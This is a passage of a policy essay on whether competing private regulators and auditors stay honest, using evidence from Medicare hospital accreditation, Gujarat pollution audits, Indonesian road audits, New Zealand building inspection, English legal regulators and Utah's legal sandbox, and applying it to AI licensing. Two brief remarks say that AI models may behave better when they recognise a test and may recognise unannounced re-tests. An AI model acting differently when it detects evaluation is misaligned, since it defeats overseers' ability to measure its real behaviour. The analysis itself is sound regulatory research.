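Crash rates would give a licensing agency much faster feedback than bioweapons testing, which is more like rating a bond that almost never defaults. The American ratings market also does not show what happens when a rating agency's survival depends on its accuracy, because the Securities and Exchange Commission could not regulate the substance of ratings.

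### How Medicare checks its accreditors

Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, must meet federal health and safety conditions. A hospital can ask state inspectors to check that it does, or it can pay a private accreditor. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, treats a hospital as meeting the conditions if it is accredited under a programme that CMS has approved. In 2021, 82 per cent of the 4,272 hospitals in Medicare used an accreditor, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025).

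Medicare's hospital accreditation system has several features of a regulatory market, since hospitals choose and pay their inspectors and the government decides who may inspect. But CMS approves accreditors mostly on procedure. It reviews an accreditor's standards, inspection methods, training, staff qualifications and finances, and can then approve its programme for up to six years (*Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)*, 2026).

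Medicare also has a check that most accreditation schemes lack. State inspectors fully re-inspect a sample of accredited facilities within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor found. If they find a serious deficiency and the accreditor reported nothing comparable, CMS counts the accreditor's inspection as a miss. The last full year of results is fiscal year 2019.

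| Type of facility | Re-inspected | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor had missed one | Published miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and mostly rural) | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% |

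The published miss rate divides misses by all re-inspections, so it depends heavily on how many facilities have problems. The rate for home health agencies was only 8 per cent because state inspectors rarely found serious deficiencies there. When they did, accreditors had missed serious deficiencies in seven cases out of eight. Across all six types of facility, accreditors had missed serious deficiencies at 93 of the 107 facilities where the state found any. Accreditors did no better the next year, with a miss rate of 45 per cent at the 40 hospitals that state inspectors re-inspected before the pandemic stopped the programme in March 2020. CMS made no such checks in fiscal 2021.

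These are poor results, but they do not measure leniency directly, because conditions in a hospital can change in 60 days and two careful inspectors may disagree. Sending two state teams to the same hospitals would show how much disagreement is normal. Plunkett reports in *2020 Report to Congress* that most of the missed deficiencies concerned buildings, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights. A faulty fire door can kill people, but it is weak evidence of how well a hospital treats heart attacks.

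Competition is not an obvious cause of the misses either. One accreditor, the Joint Commission, covered more than four in five accredited hospitals in 2021, and three much smaller rivals covered the rest. DNV, the largest rival, looked stricter on one crude measure. It reported 13 denials of accreditation and 167 hospital inspections that year, while the Joint Commission reported 4 denials and 913 inspections. The comparison is weak evidence, because new applicants made up a larger share of DNV's inspections, and accreditors must turn down new applicants if they find a serious deficiency. But it doesn't support the idea that smaller accreditors win business by being lax.

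The history of Medicare's performance scores supports the objection more strongly. From 2009, CMS graded accreditors on tasks such as notifying hospitals on time, including all the required information in letters and reporting their inspection schedules correctly. Between 2017 and 2019, accreditors' quarterly averages on these measures mostly exceeded 90 per cent, while they missed serious deficiencies at a large share of the hospitals that state inspectors checked. CMS recognised in 2020 that the scores were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors judged compliance. It has since been working on a replacement.

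CMS already had the re-inspection results and data on patients, so difficulty of measurement does not explain this choice well. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compares two accreditors' clients on 24 public measures, including deaths, infections and readmissions, at 1,043 large hospitals. An agency could start with the same data to judge accreditors partly by their clients' results, although it would have to adjust for how ill the patients were. As with California's SB 813, a government relied on procedure even where it could have measured something better.

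The re-inspections exposed the problem, but CMS could not easily punish the Joint Commission for it. In July 2020 CMS renewed its approval of the Joint Commission's hospital programme for two years instead of the maximum of six. Refusing would have left state inspectors responsible for nearly 3,000 more hospitals. The shorter term applied some pressure without that risk, though that may not be why CMS chose it.

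In June 2026, CMS published a rule that will tighten its oversight of accreditors from June 2027. Its reviews had found many weaknesses. Nine of 22 applications from accreditors between 2017 and 2021 showed that the accreditor examined too few records. One accreditor allowed only two days to inspect a critical access hospital, regardless of how many off-site clinics the hospital had. An inspector for one accreditor also held an administrative job at a facility that the accreditor was inspecting. Some accreditors sold consulting services to the hospitals they judged, which CMS saw as a possible conflict of interest. When CMS asked for comments in 2018, about half of the 128 responses, mostly from accreditors and hospitals that used the services, said there was no conflict.

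According to *Watching the Watchmen*, by the law firm Dinsmore, the rule limits this consulting and bars staff with ties to a facility from taking part in its inspection. Accreditors with unacceptable performance scores will have to publish improvement plans. Government inspectors will also watch accreditors at work.

Watching an inspection can reveal that an inspector skips records or interviews patients in front of staff. But inspectors who know they are being watched may take more care than usual, much as some AI models behave better when they recognise a test. Re-inspecting a hospital afterwards avoids this problem because the accreditor has already done its work, but it costs more because a second team must inspect the whole hospital.

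### Whether accreditation improves care

An accreditor could miss many deficiencies and still do some good, because a hospital may improve while preparing for its visit. The evidence on patients is moderately encouraging. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found benefits, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. The comparative studies that found fewer deaths came from only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and a Danish national programme. Some compared hospitals by how well they complied with accreditation standards.

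*Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, a South Korean study, reports that heart attack patients at accredited hospitals were somewhat less likely to die within 30 days, but did not have shorter stays or fewer readmissions. Accreditation may not explain the lower death rate, because hospitals that seek it may already have better managers, more money or more experienced doctors.

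Comparing the same hospitals before and after accreditation removes many of these differences. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* did this for Korean hospitals that gained accreditation in 2014, and found that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke fell significantly, while staffing and patient mix changed little. However, treatment for both conditions may have improved everywhere over those years, so accreditation may not explain the whole fall.

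*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* dealt with both problems by comparing changes at accredited hospitals with changes in a control group. Its results were much less favourable, with no significant overall gains in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. One kind of blood infection became less common, but hospital stays grew slightly longer and deaths may have increased. The researchers wondered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks, which are severe cases to begin with, had also risen.

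Accreditation seems to help in some countries and not in others, and the studies most open to selection effects should count for less. Even so, the evidence weakens the objection's implication that a regulatory market would be useless if it turned into process accreditation. A compulsory scheme would also reach weak performers that never volunteer for accreditation. Those companies have the most room to improve, though they may also be the most likely to look for a lenient inspector.

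The Korean research also suggests that checking procedures works when people know which procedures lead to good outcomes. Hospitals that met the standards for patient care, which covered areas such as diagnosis, treatment and surgery, had fewer deaths than hospitals that did not. Doctors know a great deal about which of these steps save lives, because they can count the patients who survive. Patient care is therefore closer to Ouchi's tin-can factory than to his research laboratory.

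### What carries over to AI

The sizes of these effects depend on the details of car tests, bonds and hospitals, so they can't be used to forecast effects in AI. The incentives behind them carry over better, and they look worse for AI because a private regulator might have only two or three developers as clients. The average New York garage made about 600 tests a year, so it risked only a tiny part of its business by failing a car, while a regulator that failed a developer could lose much of its business. But having so few developers would also make it easier for the government to supervise the regulators. State inspectors repeated about 7 per cent of the inspections of accredited hospitals in 2019, whereas an agency with a few dozen AI assessments to supervise could examine all of them closely if it had the expertise.

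It also matters who a bad inspection harms. A driver with an undeserved pass saves the cost of a repair, while other people breathe the exhaust. Severe misuse of AI is similar, because the developer earns the revenue and the victims may never have used its product. Patients, however, can complain, sue or go to another hospital, which gives hospitals a reason to take accreditation seriously. The benefits found in hospitals are therefore a better guide to problems that an AI company's customers would notice, such as an unreliable medical chatbot, than to bioweapons or loss of control.

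Leniency would also be much harder to detect among AI regulators. Bennett and colleagues could find an effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point because they had 28 million tests of fairly similar cars. A handful of private regulators might assess a few dozen advanced models a year, each different from the last. Even if competition made these regulators far more lenient than New York's garages, researchers using the same method would probably not detect it.

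## What field experiments on auditors show

Researchers studying New York's garages needed millions of car tests because they had to infer leniency from pass rates. Economists in India and Indonesia needed only a few hundred factories and roads, because they could take their own measurements and compare them with the official reports. They also chose at random which factories and villages got stricter checks, so other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the results.

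### Gujarat's ordinary audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this system and then tested a reform of it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

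On paper, the auditors met most of the conditions an accreditation body would impose. An audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not keep a client for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Auditors competed hard on price. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, and plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably inventing at least some of their readings. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

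Duflo and colleagues sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors had. The results were clearest for particulates, the fine particles in chimney smoke. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, including 73 per cent that were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that the auditors were writing down numbers within the limit instead of measuring.

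This evidence strongly supports the claim that competition rewards low prices and leniency when licences depend on procedure. It does not isolate the effect of competition, since every plant in the ordinary system could choose its auditor. But the reports were almost useless even though the auditors met the requirements for degrees, certificates and rotation.

### What happened when plants lost the choice

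The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010, of which 240 stayed under the ordinary system. At the other 233, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced "back-checks" on a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. State inspectors similarly re-inspect some of Medicare's accredited hospitals.

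In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

*d* = (*a* − *b*) / *s*,

where *a* is the auditor's reading, *b* is the back-check and *s* is the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged *d* across pollutants to get a score for each auditor. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

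Auditors became much more honest. The estimates for all pollutants imply roughly these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | According to auditors | According to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just under the limit, while the back-checks found 14 per cent in that range.

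The reform also reduced pollution. When engineers sampled the plants about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform, almost entirely because of cleaner water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. Capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

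The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement. These plants were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or had its power cut off in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

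### Which parts of the reform mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy began a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began in January, but did not jump at the other plants. This suggests that auditors had still been under-reporting pollution and stopped when they were paid for accuracy. However, the researchers did not randomise the timing, so anything else that changed for the reformed plants that January could have caused the jump.

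Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the reformed one. This comparison rules out the possibility that the reform simply attracted better auditors.

There are also good theoretical reasons to think the parts needed one another. In the earlier condition, *p* × *V* ≥ *g*, random assignment reduces the gain from leniency (*g*), because a plant cannot rehire a lenient auditor. Back-checks raise the risk of losing the work (*p*), and better pay raises the value of keeping it (*V*). Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay without changing how they audit. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some back-checks.

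Random assignment poses a problem for regulatory markets because it removes the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on. Under the Gujarat reform, an auditor could not win a plant's business by being cheaper, better or more lenient. Paying auditors for accuracy then restored some competition, but over a quality that the researchers could measure.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the ordinary audit system was so bad that nobody needed a long, expensive trial to improve on it, and that independent, randomly assigned audits were already common for small public works in some Indian states. The point about the baseline is fair, and it suggests that reforming how companies hire AI evaluators may achieve less than the reform did in Gujarat, because few AI evaluators are likely to skip their measurements as often as Gujarat's auditors seem to have done.

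Indian governments have since adopted parts of the reform. Gujarat's regulator approved random allocation, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the trial. National rules followed in August 2025. They provide for an agency to certify auditors and monitor their performance (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). Certification depends on qualifications and experience or an exam, and auditors are assigned at random (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility. Random assignment should help, but the Gujarat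 trial gives little reason to expect accurate reports unless someone also re-measures the pollution.

### Random inspections and the worst polluters

The same economists ran a second trial in Gujarat, this time of the regulator's own inspections. The trial covered 960 plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that hosts their work. At 481 of them, the researchers paid for enough extra inspections to reach the legal minimum. Each of these plants got at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator could not choose which of them got the extra visits.

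*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that more than doubled the number of inspections but raised compliance only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. In simulations based on the trial, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about plants.

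Random checks thus seem useful for learning how honest an auditor is, but they are a poor way to find the worst offenders. Suppose a private regulator has 100 clients and five of them are dangerous. Ten random checks have about a 58 per cent chance of missing all five. The same ten checks could still give a fair idea of how often the private regulator's reports are wrong, if errors are common. An agency that oversees thousands of hiring tools cannot check them all, and would therefore need both random and targeted checks.

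### Digging up roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested government audits across 608 village road projects in Java. Villages received an average of about $8,900 each and hired their own workers and suppliers, which gave local officials opportunities to steal. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of an audit. Olken arranged for officials in 283 villages to learn, before construction began, that government auditors would certainly come and read out their findings at a public meeting.

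After construction, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers about wages. The team also built and measured four short test roads to learn how much material disappears even without theft. They counted as missing the difference between what a village said it had spent and the road's estimated cost.

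The promise of an audit reduced missing spending from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent. The size of the effect is uncertain, since Olken's estimates range from about 5 to 9 percentage points and the smallest is not statistically significant. The audits still look worthwhile, because each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

Almost a fifth of the money went missing even though officials knew auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but mostly procedural ones, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, which rarely proved theft. As in Gujarat, the checks worked best when the people being checked had a lot to lose from exposure. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

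One of Olken's findings supports procedural checks. Villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist had 5.5 percentage points less money missing. The auditors' score for the physical quality of the project had no clear relation to theft. Paperwork can therefore be a useful sign of results that auditors cannot see, but we know this only because researchers dug up the roads to estimate how much money was missing.

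Officials may also have shifted their misconduct to hiring on the project, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely, compared with an average of 30 per cent for all households. Olken notes that officials under scrutiny may have wanted workers they trusted. But if the jobs were favours, the shift is what Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict when someone measures only one of two tasks.

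Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, which had little effect on average. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), which builds on the experiment, reports that villagers' participation substantially reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but did not reduce it where there was one. If private regulators reacted the same way, heavy government checking could make them less inclined to expose lenient rivals. This is speculative, because a business competing for clients has motives that a villager does not.

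### What a back-check needs

All three trials relied on something that a second person could measure. Someone can sample a chimney again two weeks later, and the rock in a road stays in place. But the second person still needs access. Olken had to drop about 12 per cent of projects, some because villages had asphalted the road and refused to let engineers break the surface.

Government could obtain *b*, the back-check reading, for a private regulator of self-driving cars by comparing reported crashes and mileage with vehicle logs and insurance claims. For everyday chatbot behaviour, a second group of reviewers could read the same sample of conversations as the first. The two groups would disagree more often than two pollution meters, but government could measure the disagreement and allow for it.

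For bioweapons misuse, a second team could repeat the private regulator's tests on the same model. This could expose a regulator that had invented results or skipped tests, which was the main problem in Gujarat. But *b* would then be another test score, not a measure of the risk of an attack. If both teams used the same weak method, *d* would be zero, but both could be wrong.

A second team could instead search for dangers in its own way. Finding a serious flaw that the private regulator had missed would be good evidence that the regulator had done poor work. Finding nothing would be less informative, because the model might be safe or both teams might have failed.

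The chance of exposure would also be much lower than in Gujarat. If an auditor there falsified readings at ten plants, each with a one-in-five chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one back-check was about 89 per cent, and a back-check would probably reveal the lie. A lenient private regulator might approve two models, each with a serious flaw. If government re-tests each model with the same one-in-five probability, and each re-test has a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of exposing the regulator is about 12 per cent. Re-testing both models would raise it to 51 per cent, but government would not know the 30 per cent figure, because it could not count the flaws that nobody had found.

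Unannounced re-tests would also help less with AI models than they did with Gujarat's plants. The plants knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls just for that day, which unannounced back-checks prevented. An AI model that can recognise a test from its content may do so even if the developer had no warning, so the re-test could repeat the original error.

Paying AI testers for accuracy would be risky. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same standard procedures, so matching the back-check was a good sign of honesty. If government paid AI testers for agreeing with a second team, the testers would have a reason to use whatever methods they expected that team to use. A tester with a better method might find a danger that the second team missed, and lose money for reporting it.

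## Three cases of outcome-based licensing outside AI

Some harms stay hidden for years, unlike the smoke that engineers in Gujarat could measure as it left the chimney. Three governments have dealt with such harms through systems that partly resemble a regulatory market. New Zealand set performance goals for buildings and let private inspectors compete with councils. England and Wales have a public board that oversees several legal regulators. Utah licensed unconventional legal services and tracked complaints of harm to their clients. None of the three held competing private regulators to an outcome target, so each case tests only part of a regulatory market.

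### New Zealand's leaky homes

In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed rules about how to build with rules about how buildings should perform. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the purpose was to encourage innovation and efficiency, which is close to what Hadfield and Clark want from AI regulation. Owners could also choose either the local council or a private certifier as their inspector. A national body, the Building Industry Authority, approved certifiers for particular kinds of work.

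The new code took effect on 1 January 1993. It required roofs and outside walls to "prevent the penetration of water that could cause undue dampness" or damage. This requirement specifies an outcome, but an inspector who signs off a new house cannot tell whether it will leak in five years. The law required only that the inspector be "satisfied on reasonable grounds", and did not mandate any inspection during construction.

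Many buildings leaked. In the 1990s developers built large numbers of apartments and houses in a Mediterranean style, with flat plastered walls, balconies and little or no roof overhang. Water got in through the joints, could not drain or dry out, and rotted the timber frames. In the main inquiry, *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002) saw frames that had largely rotted within two years of construction. But the damage was inside the walls, and people had reasons to keep quiet about it. Owners worried about the value of their homes, and builders worried about lawsuits, many of which seem to have ended in confidential settlements.

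The Authority set up the inquiry in early 2002 in response to complaints from industry organisations and media stories (Building Industry Authority's *Leaking Buildings* (2002)). According to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*, it did not tell the responsible minister about the problem until 30 April that year, and its chairman later apologised for the delay. By 30 April, the code had been in force for more than nine years.

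Even the inquiry had few measurements. Its best data came from a private surveying firm that had inspected 287 homes for prospective buyers and found that about 60 per cent let in too much moisture. Critics called the sample unrepresentative. Hunn and colleagues guessed that repairs to a decade's worth of apartments with the suspect cladding might cost NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million, and reported that some people thought even that was too high.

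Later estimates were far higher. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the total liability. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives a range of up to NZ$33 billion, based on 110,000 homes at NZ$300,000 each. The inquiry's figure covered only apartments, so the estimates are not directly comparable, but it seems nobody in 2002 knew even roughly how large the problem was.

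The same inspectors also checked whether buildings were structurally sound. The official guidance gave detailed criteria for structure, but for damp, the guidance on verifying windows, doors and claddings in houses ran to nine lines. People in the industry told Hunn and colleagues that the damp provisions were so vague that inspectors avoided them and put their effort into structure instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two competing tasks would predict this, though the evidence here is testimony rather than measurement.

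Inspectors came to rely on documents. The Authority ran an official accreditation scheme for building products, but suppliers found it slow and expensive, and it had accredited only 11 products, none of them claddings. Suppliers instead used appraisals, mainly from BRANZ, the country's main building research organisation. BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific tests of whether these systems kept the weather out. Councils and certifiers generally accepted the appraisals anyway, often without challenge. An outcome-based law had led to checks on paperwork, which is broadly consistent with the objection.

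There is also some evidence that competition made inspections worse. Few inspectors checked walls just before the cladding went on, when they could still see whether builders had fitted the strips that keep water out of the joints. Several people said this was because "the market level of inspection fees will not allow it".

But Hunn and colleagues found little difference in performance between private certifiers and councils, and did not think either had been a fundamental cause of the leaks. Councils had pressures of their own. Some judged their staff by how quickly they issued consents, and some local politicians wanted to attract developers. Since councils competed with certifiers for the same work, we cannot tell how they would have behaved without competition.

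The leaks had many other causes. Builders had switched to untreated timber, which seems to rot much faster when wet. A large site could have more than 50 subcontractors, with nobody clearly in charge of keeping water out. Companies that built standard houses in large numbers generally avoided the problem, though under the same law. Vancouver and North Carolina had similar leaks without New Zealand's Building Act. In Vancouver, more than half of the 800 low-rise apartment complexes built between 1980 and 1995 leaked.

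Outcome-based rules were therefore not the only cause of the disaster. The regulatory system probably did the most damage by failing to notice and respond to the leaks. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the law. Vancouver had restricted the riskiest kind of cladding in 1996, so New Zealand could have learned from Vancouver's experience years before the inquiry.

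Hunn and colleagues wanted to keep the performance-based system but add more prescriptive guidance, better training and checks on product appraisers. The Building Act 2004 went further by abolishing the Authority and requiring councils to gain accreditation before they could approve building work. The code kept its performance goals, but accreditation is based on process, and councils must show that they have suitable staff, procedures and records.

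Accreditation did not end the leaks. BRANZ's *Industry perceptions* (2020) cites several studies that found them in houses less than ten years old. Without a reliable count from before the reform, it is hard to know whether leaks became less common.

### Legal regulation in England and Wales

The Legal Services Act 2007 created the Legal Services Board to oversee the bodies that regulate lawyers in England and Wales. These bodies grew out of professional associations. The two largest, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) and the Bar Standards Board, cover more than 90 per cent of legal professionals, according to Today's Wills and Probate. Lawyers have little choice of regulator, so the case is a weak test of competition between regulators. But the Board, like a licensing agency in a regulatory market, has to judge whether other regulators are doing their job.

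Since April 2024 the Board has assessed each regulator against three standards: whether it is well led, whether its approach to regulation is effective, and whether its operations are effective and focused on the public interest. The last two standards leave room for evidence about what happens to clients. However, *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (Lloyd, 2026) found that the assessments gave only a narrow view of results, because they used proxies such as timeliness, adherence to standards, quality of decisions and internal governance. Lloyd warned that a regulator could satisfy every procedural requirement "while still failing to improve outcomes or reduce harm". Most of the people Lloyd consulted thought the assessments were too reactive and too concerned with process.

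The collapse of the law firm Axiom Ince exposed the problem. The firm had grown quickly by taking over other firms, and the SRA stepped in in October 2023 after it emerged that somebody had misappropriated more than £60 million of clients' money. The Board's assessments had identified some weaknesses at the SRA, but Lloyd found that they did not adequately signal the scale of those weaknesses.

The Board then became much tougher. In May 2025 it decided to give the SRA binding directions (Legal Services Board). In March 2026 it published further directions after a review of how the SRA had handled another firm, SSB Law Group (Solicitors Regulation Authority, *LSB Directions and improving our regulatory approach*). It also issued a formal public censure (Legal Services Board, *Annual Report*, 2026).

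Bad results prompted these actions, but the remedies were mostly new procedures. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA performance targets* (2026) include a framework for risk and intelligence, a framework for harms and a review of how the organisation handles data. These are reasonable measures, and might have helped the SRA to spot Axiom Ince sooner. But the SRA could complete all of them without clients losing any less money.

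By May 2026 a third firm, PM Law, had failed, and the client money lost there and at Axiom Ince came to about £100 million (Legal Services Board, 2026). The Board asked for an outside audit of the SRA's progress. Berkeley Partnership's *LSB Directions Independent Assurance Review Report* found that the SRA had largely met the commitments in its plan but still had to show that the changes were improving results. In September the Board announced further enforcement and more frequent outside checks, to provide evidence that the reforms were achieving the required outcome (New Law Journal, *SRA to face increased enforcement*, 2026). The Board had moved only gradually from procedures towards outcomes.

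Missing money is easy to measure once somebody looks for it, so this case doesn't fit the objection that oversight is procedural because nobody can measure outcomes. The SRA also runs a fund that compensates clients, which costs about £40 million a year. The Board could, and perhaps should, track these losses, but it would learn less from them than their precision suggests, because a few large collapses account for so much of the total.

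Suppose strict supervision allows one major collapse every four years on average and lax supervision allows one every two. The chance of at most one collapse in five years is then about 64 per cent under the strict regulator and 29 per cent under the lax one. Such a record would be some evidence that a regulator is strict, but hardly enough to decide whether it should keep its licence.

The Board would also struggle to use its strongest sanction under the Act, which is to recommend that the government cancel a regulator's authority, because somebody else would then have to supervise most of the country's lawyers. Medicare had the same difficulty with its dominant hospital accreditor.

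### Utah's legal sandbox

In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court opened a "sandbox", a trial in which it relaxed some of the usual rules for approved providers of legal services. Companies could have owners who were not lawyers, and some could use non-lawyers or software to give legal help. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, report that Utah based the sandbox largely on a 2019 proposal by Hadfield and Lucy Ricca. The court supervised the providers directly rather than through private regulators, so the sandbox tests Hadfield's ideas about outcomes but not her ideas about competition.

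The court's founding order placed unusual emphasis on measurement. Regulators were to compare the risk to consumers with the risk from existing legal services, and to set "probabilistic thresholds for acceptable levels of harm". Providers had to report every service they sold, including the price, legal outcome and any complaint. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists the three harms that counted: a client gets an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, fails to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or buys an unnecessary or inappropriate service.

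By January 2024 providers had delivered 76,216 services and the court's Innovation Office had received 14 complaints, nine of them about one of the three harms. That is one complaint for about every 5,400 services and one complaint of harm for about every 8,500. (Cornett and colleagues give the first figure as one in 4,011, which does not match their own count.)

These numbers are encouraging, but they cannot prove that the services were safe. A client who never learns about a legal right is unlikely to complain about losing it. Some mistakes also take decades to appear. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the most common service in 15 of the first 18 months with data, and a client may die before anyone finds a fault in the will. The nine complaints are also consistent with 1 per cent of all the services having harmed a client. In that case, there would have been about 760 harmed clients,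 and only one in 85 would have complained.

Reviews of actual work could have filled the gap. Cornett and colleagues describe a procedure in which a provider gathered 20 files and removed the clients' names, and two lawyers with relevant expertise then assessed the files independently. The court could therefore find poor work even if the client had not noticed it. However, because the provider gathered the files itself, the reviewers might not have seen its worst work.

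Only three reviews took place during the period studied, and all three found the services at least satisfactory, with no material or substantial harm. If each review covered the standard 20 files, chosen at random, finding no such harm in 60 files would still be consistent with a true harm rate of nearly 5 per cent. The reviews also covered only the middle tier of a three-tier system that ranked providers by how far they departed from ordinary legal practice.

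The court had no good benchmark either, because nobody systematically tracks the same harms among Utah's ordinary lawyers. Lawyers, their employees or form-filling software with a lawyer's involvement provided about four-fifths of the sandbox's services, so the low complaint rate is only weak evidence about help from non-lawyers.

The court twice narrowed the sandbox. In March 2023 it began requiring providers to offer something that could reach people the legal market served poorly. It also added background checks and made providers survey their clients, after critics said waiting for complaints was too passive. In September 2024 it required providers to show that they would reach such people in Utah, and told existing providers that could not do so to leave. The court had authorised 51 providers by January 2024. An undated list from the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation, presumably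 from after the second change, has seven.

Evidence of harm does not seem to have been the reason. The court said that many providers with fairly conventional services were taking up staff time that should go to those with more to offer consumers. In an interim report to the Utah Supreme Court (2026), its committee on regulatory reform added that some companies from outside Utah had used the relaxed rules to market themselves, often without clear benefits for Utahns, and that no company with the new ownership structures had measurably improved access to justice. Resistance from parts of the legal profession may also have mattered, since people who ran the sandbox told Cornett and colleagues that it had influenced the sandbox's rules.

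The narrowing was still a response to results, though the results concerned benefits rather than harms. A private AI regulator's licence could have the same gap if it capped only the harm among clients, because the regulator could keep the licence by approving products that did very little.

The committee described both complaint handling and data tracking as "resource intensive". The data also became harder for outsiders to use. The Innovation Office published its last detailed monthly report in January 2024, and in early 2025 it replaced the old reports on its website with a shorter summary.

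The sandbox is due to end in 2027. The committee was considering ideas for what would replace it, including a simpler system of registration and reporting, a 49 per cent limit on ownership by non-lawyers, and a requirement to follow lawyers' rules of professional conduct. The last two would regulate structure and conduct, so Utah may also rely more on procedure than it first intended.

### Delay, data and the power to remove a licence

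| | New Zealand | England and Wales | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| When harm shows | Frames can rot within two years, but the damage is hidden inside the walls | Often only when a firm collapses | Soon for some services, after decades for others |
| Data on results | No reliable count of leaks | Losses, complaints and compensation claims, but assessments relied mainly on proxies | Reports on every service, but few complaints, three reviews and no benchmark |
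| Power to remove a licence | The Authority approved private certifiers, but not councils | Exists in law, but hard to use against the largest regulators | The court could remove any provider |
| What changed | Councils needed accreditation | New procedures, then demands for evidence of results | Most providers left, because of limited benefits and resources |

In each case, people could eventually measure the main harm, at least in part, by opening a wall, adding up the missing money or examining a client's file. These cases suggest that an outcome that appears late can cause much the same trouble as one that nobody can measure, which is the kind the objection focuses on.

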